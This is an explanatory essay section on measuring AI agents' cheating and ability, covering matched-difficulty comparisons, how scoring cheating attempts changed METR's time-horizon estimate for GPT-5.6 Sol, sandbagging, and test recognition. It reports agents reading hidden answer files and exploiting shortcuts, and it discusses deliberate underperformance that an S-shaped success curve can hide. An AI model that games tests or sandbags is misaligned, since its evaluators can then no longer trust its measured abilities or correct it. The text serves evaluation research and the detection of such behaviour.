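### Comparing cheating at equal settings or equal success

If models cheat mainly when honest work fails, a weaker model will cheat more often at the same setting even if it is no more inclined to cheat. Suppose two delivery agents cheat in 40% of the runs they would otherwise fail. At one setting, the stronger agent would fail 20% of runs and the weaker 60%. They therefore cheat in 8% and 24% of runs (all values illustrative):

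| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting: would fail honestly | 20% | 60% |
| Same setting: cheats | 8% | 24% |
| Matched settings: would fail honestly | 40% | 40% |
| Matched settings: cheats | 16% | 16% |

Testing at equal settings gives each agent the same instances, shortcut and step limit. This is useful in practice, since a company with 20 deliveries a day wants to know how often each agent would cheat on 20 deliveries. But it doesn't control the number of honest failures, so the threefold difference doesn't show which agent is more inclined to cheat.

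Testing both agents at the same honest success rate removes that difference. The tester finds a setting for each agent at which it would fail 40% of runs if it worked honestly, perhaps 20 deliveries for the stronger agent and 8 for the weaker. But the agents now have different tasks. The stronger agent reads more records and takes more steps, so it has more opportunities to find the shortcut, and the shortcut saves it more work. If it cheated more, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent or the larger task was responsible. Keeping the shortcut equally visible and giving both agents the same number of spare steps would help, but the tasks would still differ.

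Dividing the cheating rate by the honest failure rate is a simpler correction that gives 40% for both agents in the table, but it fails if agents also cheat on tasks they could have solved. Suppose both agents also cheat in 10% of the runs they would otherwise pass. At the same setting, the stronger agent cheats in 16% of runs (0.4 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%) and the weaker in 28%. Dividing by their failure rates gives 80% and 47%, which makes the stronger agent look worse although the two behave identically. At matched settings, both would cheat in 22% of runs. Measuring each agent at several difficulty levels and plotting cheating against honest success would show how often it cheats on tasks it would otherwise fail and on tasks it would otherwise pass.

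All these comparisons need an honest success rate, which the tester can't observe in a run where the agent cheats. The tester can estimate it by running the same kind of instance with the shortcut removed. This can underestimate ability, because agents may waste steps looking for a shortcut that isn't there. In Gui's tests, nearly every model searched the environment for an answer, though it contained none.

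Roth and colleagues instead report the win rate in games where the agent didn't cheat. This can overestimate ability if agents cheat mostly on hard instances. Suppose that without cheating, an agent would win 90% of 50 easy games and 10% of 50 hard ones, or 50% overall. If it cheats in half the hard games, it wins an average of 47.5 of the remaining 75, or 63%.

Even with this bias, the measure can sometimes rule out honest failure as the explanation for a difference. In 11 games with a hidden answer file, OpenAI's o3 read the file in 29.1% of 55 runs and won 74% of its honest games. GPT-5.4 mini never read the file and won 34%. Even if every game in which o3 cheated is counted as a loss, o3 won about half of its games, which is still more than GPT-5.4 mini. o3 may have been more willing to cheat or better at finding the file, and the win rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

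### How scoring moves the edge

How a tester scores cheating attempts can change a system's measured ability as much as task difficulty does. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a delivery setting, passing 20 honestly, failing 20 honestly and cheating in 60. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. The setting's difficulty is then above, below or exactly at the midpoint of the agent's edge, respectively.

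This happened when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. R&D World reports the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
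| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13–11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is also far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable readings.

Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated changes which tasks remain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The remaining attempts can also be misleading, since a model may give up on honest work in the attempts that are going worst. The interval for the horizon extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data put almost no upper limit on it.

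Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without it, and counting it as success assumes the opposite. If the detector is accurate and removing the shortcuts wouldn't affect the other attempts, the success rate without cheating lies between the two results, which are 20% and 80% in the delivery example. The tester can narrow this range by removing the shortcuts and rerunning the affected tasks. Undetected cheating would raise the result under all three rules, so a report should explain how the tester looked for it.

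The choice of rule affects calibration too. If a designer tunes a level to 50% success and the verifier accepts cheating, the honest success rate could be far lower. A later model that cheats less would then score worse at that level even if it were better at scheduling.

### When the system isn't trying

Calibration by success rate also assumes that the system is trying. A system can score poorly because it makes little effort, or because it deliberately hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the measured limit reflects how the system behaved in the test rather than what it can do.

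In BAITBENCH, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 judged runs contained no logged experiments. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs where it did log experiments, so its low overall rate came largely from runs in which it did little recorded work. Nothing suggests that this low engagement was deliberate.

Sandbagging can be impossible to detect from a success curve. The delivery agent described earlier has a midpoint of 16 deliveries. If it acted like an agent with a midpoint of 10, it would pass 29% of instances at 16 deliveries instead of 50%, and its results would still form a normal S-shaped curve. More attempts would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Even an upper limit based on hundreds of failures would apply only while the agent kept sandbagging.

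Cruder forms of deliberate underperformance leave signs in the results. An agent that deliberately failed 30% of all attempts would pass at most 70%, even at a level that every competent system should pass. An agent might also fail easy instances while passing harder ones of the same type. On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance suggests that the system can identify some of the correct answers and avoids them. With 100 four-option questions, random guessing gives 15 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time. A faulty answer key could produce the same result, so the tester should check the key first.

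A more direct check is to run the same kind of instance with different stated consequences. Evaluators could tell the agent in one version that a high score will lead to wider use, and in another that it will lead to restrictions. If success differs by more than chance, the wording has changed the agent's behaviour, because its ability and the tasks are the same. No difference would be weaker evidence, since the agent might ignore both statements or hide its ability in both versions.

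Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gui reports that some models realised they were in a sandboxed benchmark and continued trying to cheat, so recognition doesn't necessarily lead to better behaviour. Generated tasks may be easy to recognise because they repeat the same template and use invented data. Harder tasks could be even easier to recognise, since an ordinary customer rarely sends 30 constraints and 100 irrelevant records, and recognition would then be another confound. The tester can check for this by writing each delivery setting in two styles, one resembling real company records and the other plainly artificial. If the gap in success or cheating between the styles grows at harder levels, part of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from how artificial the tasks look.
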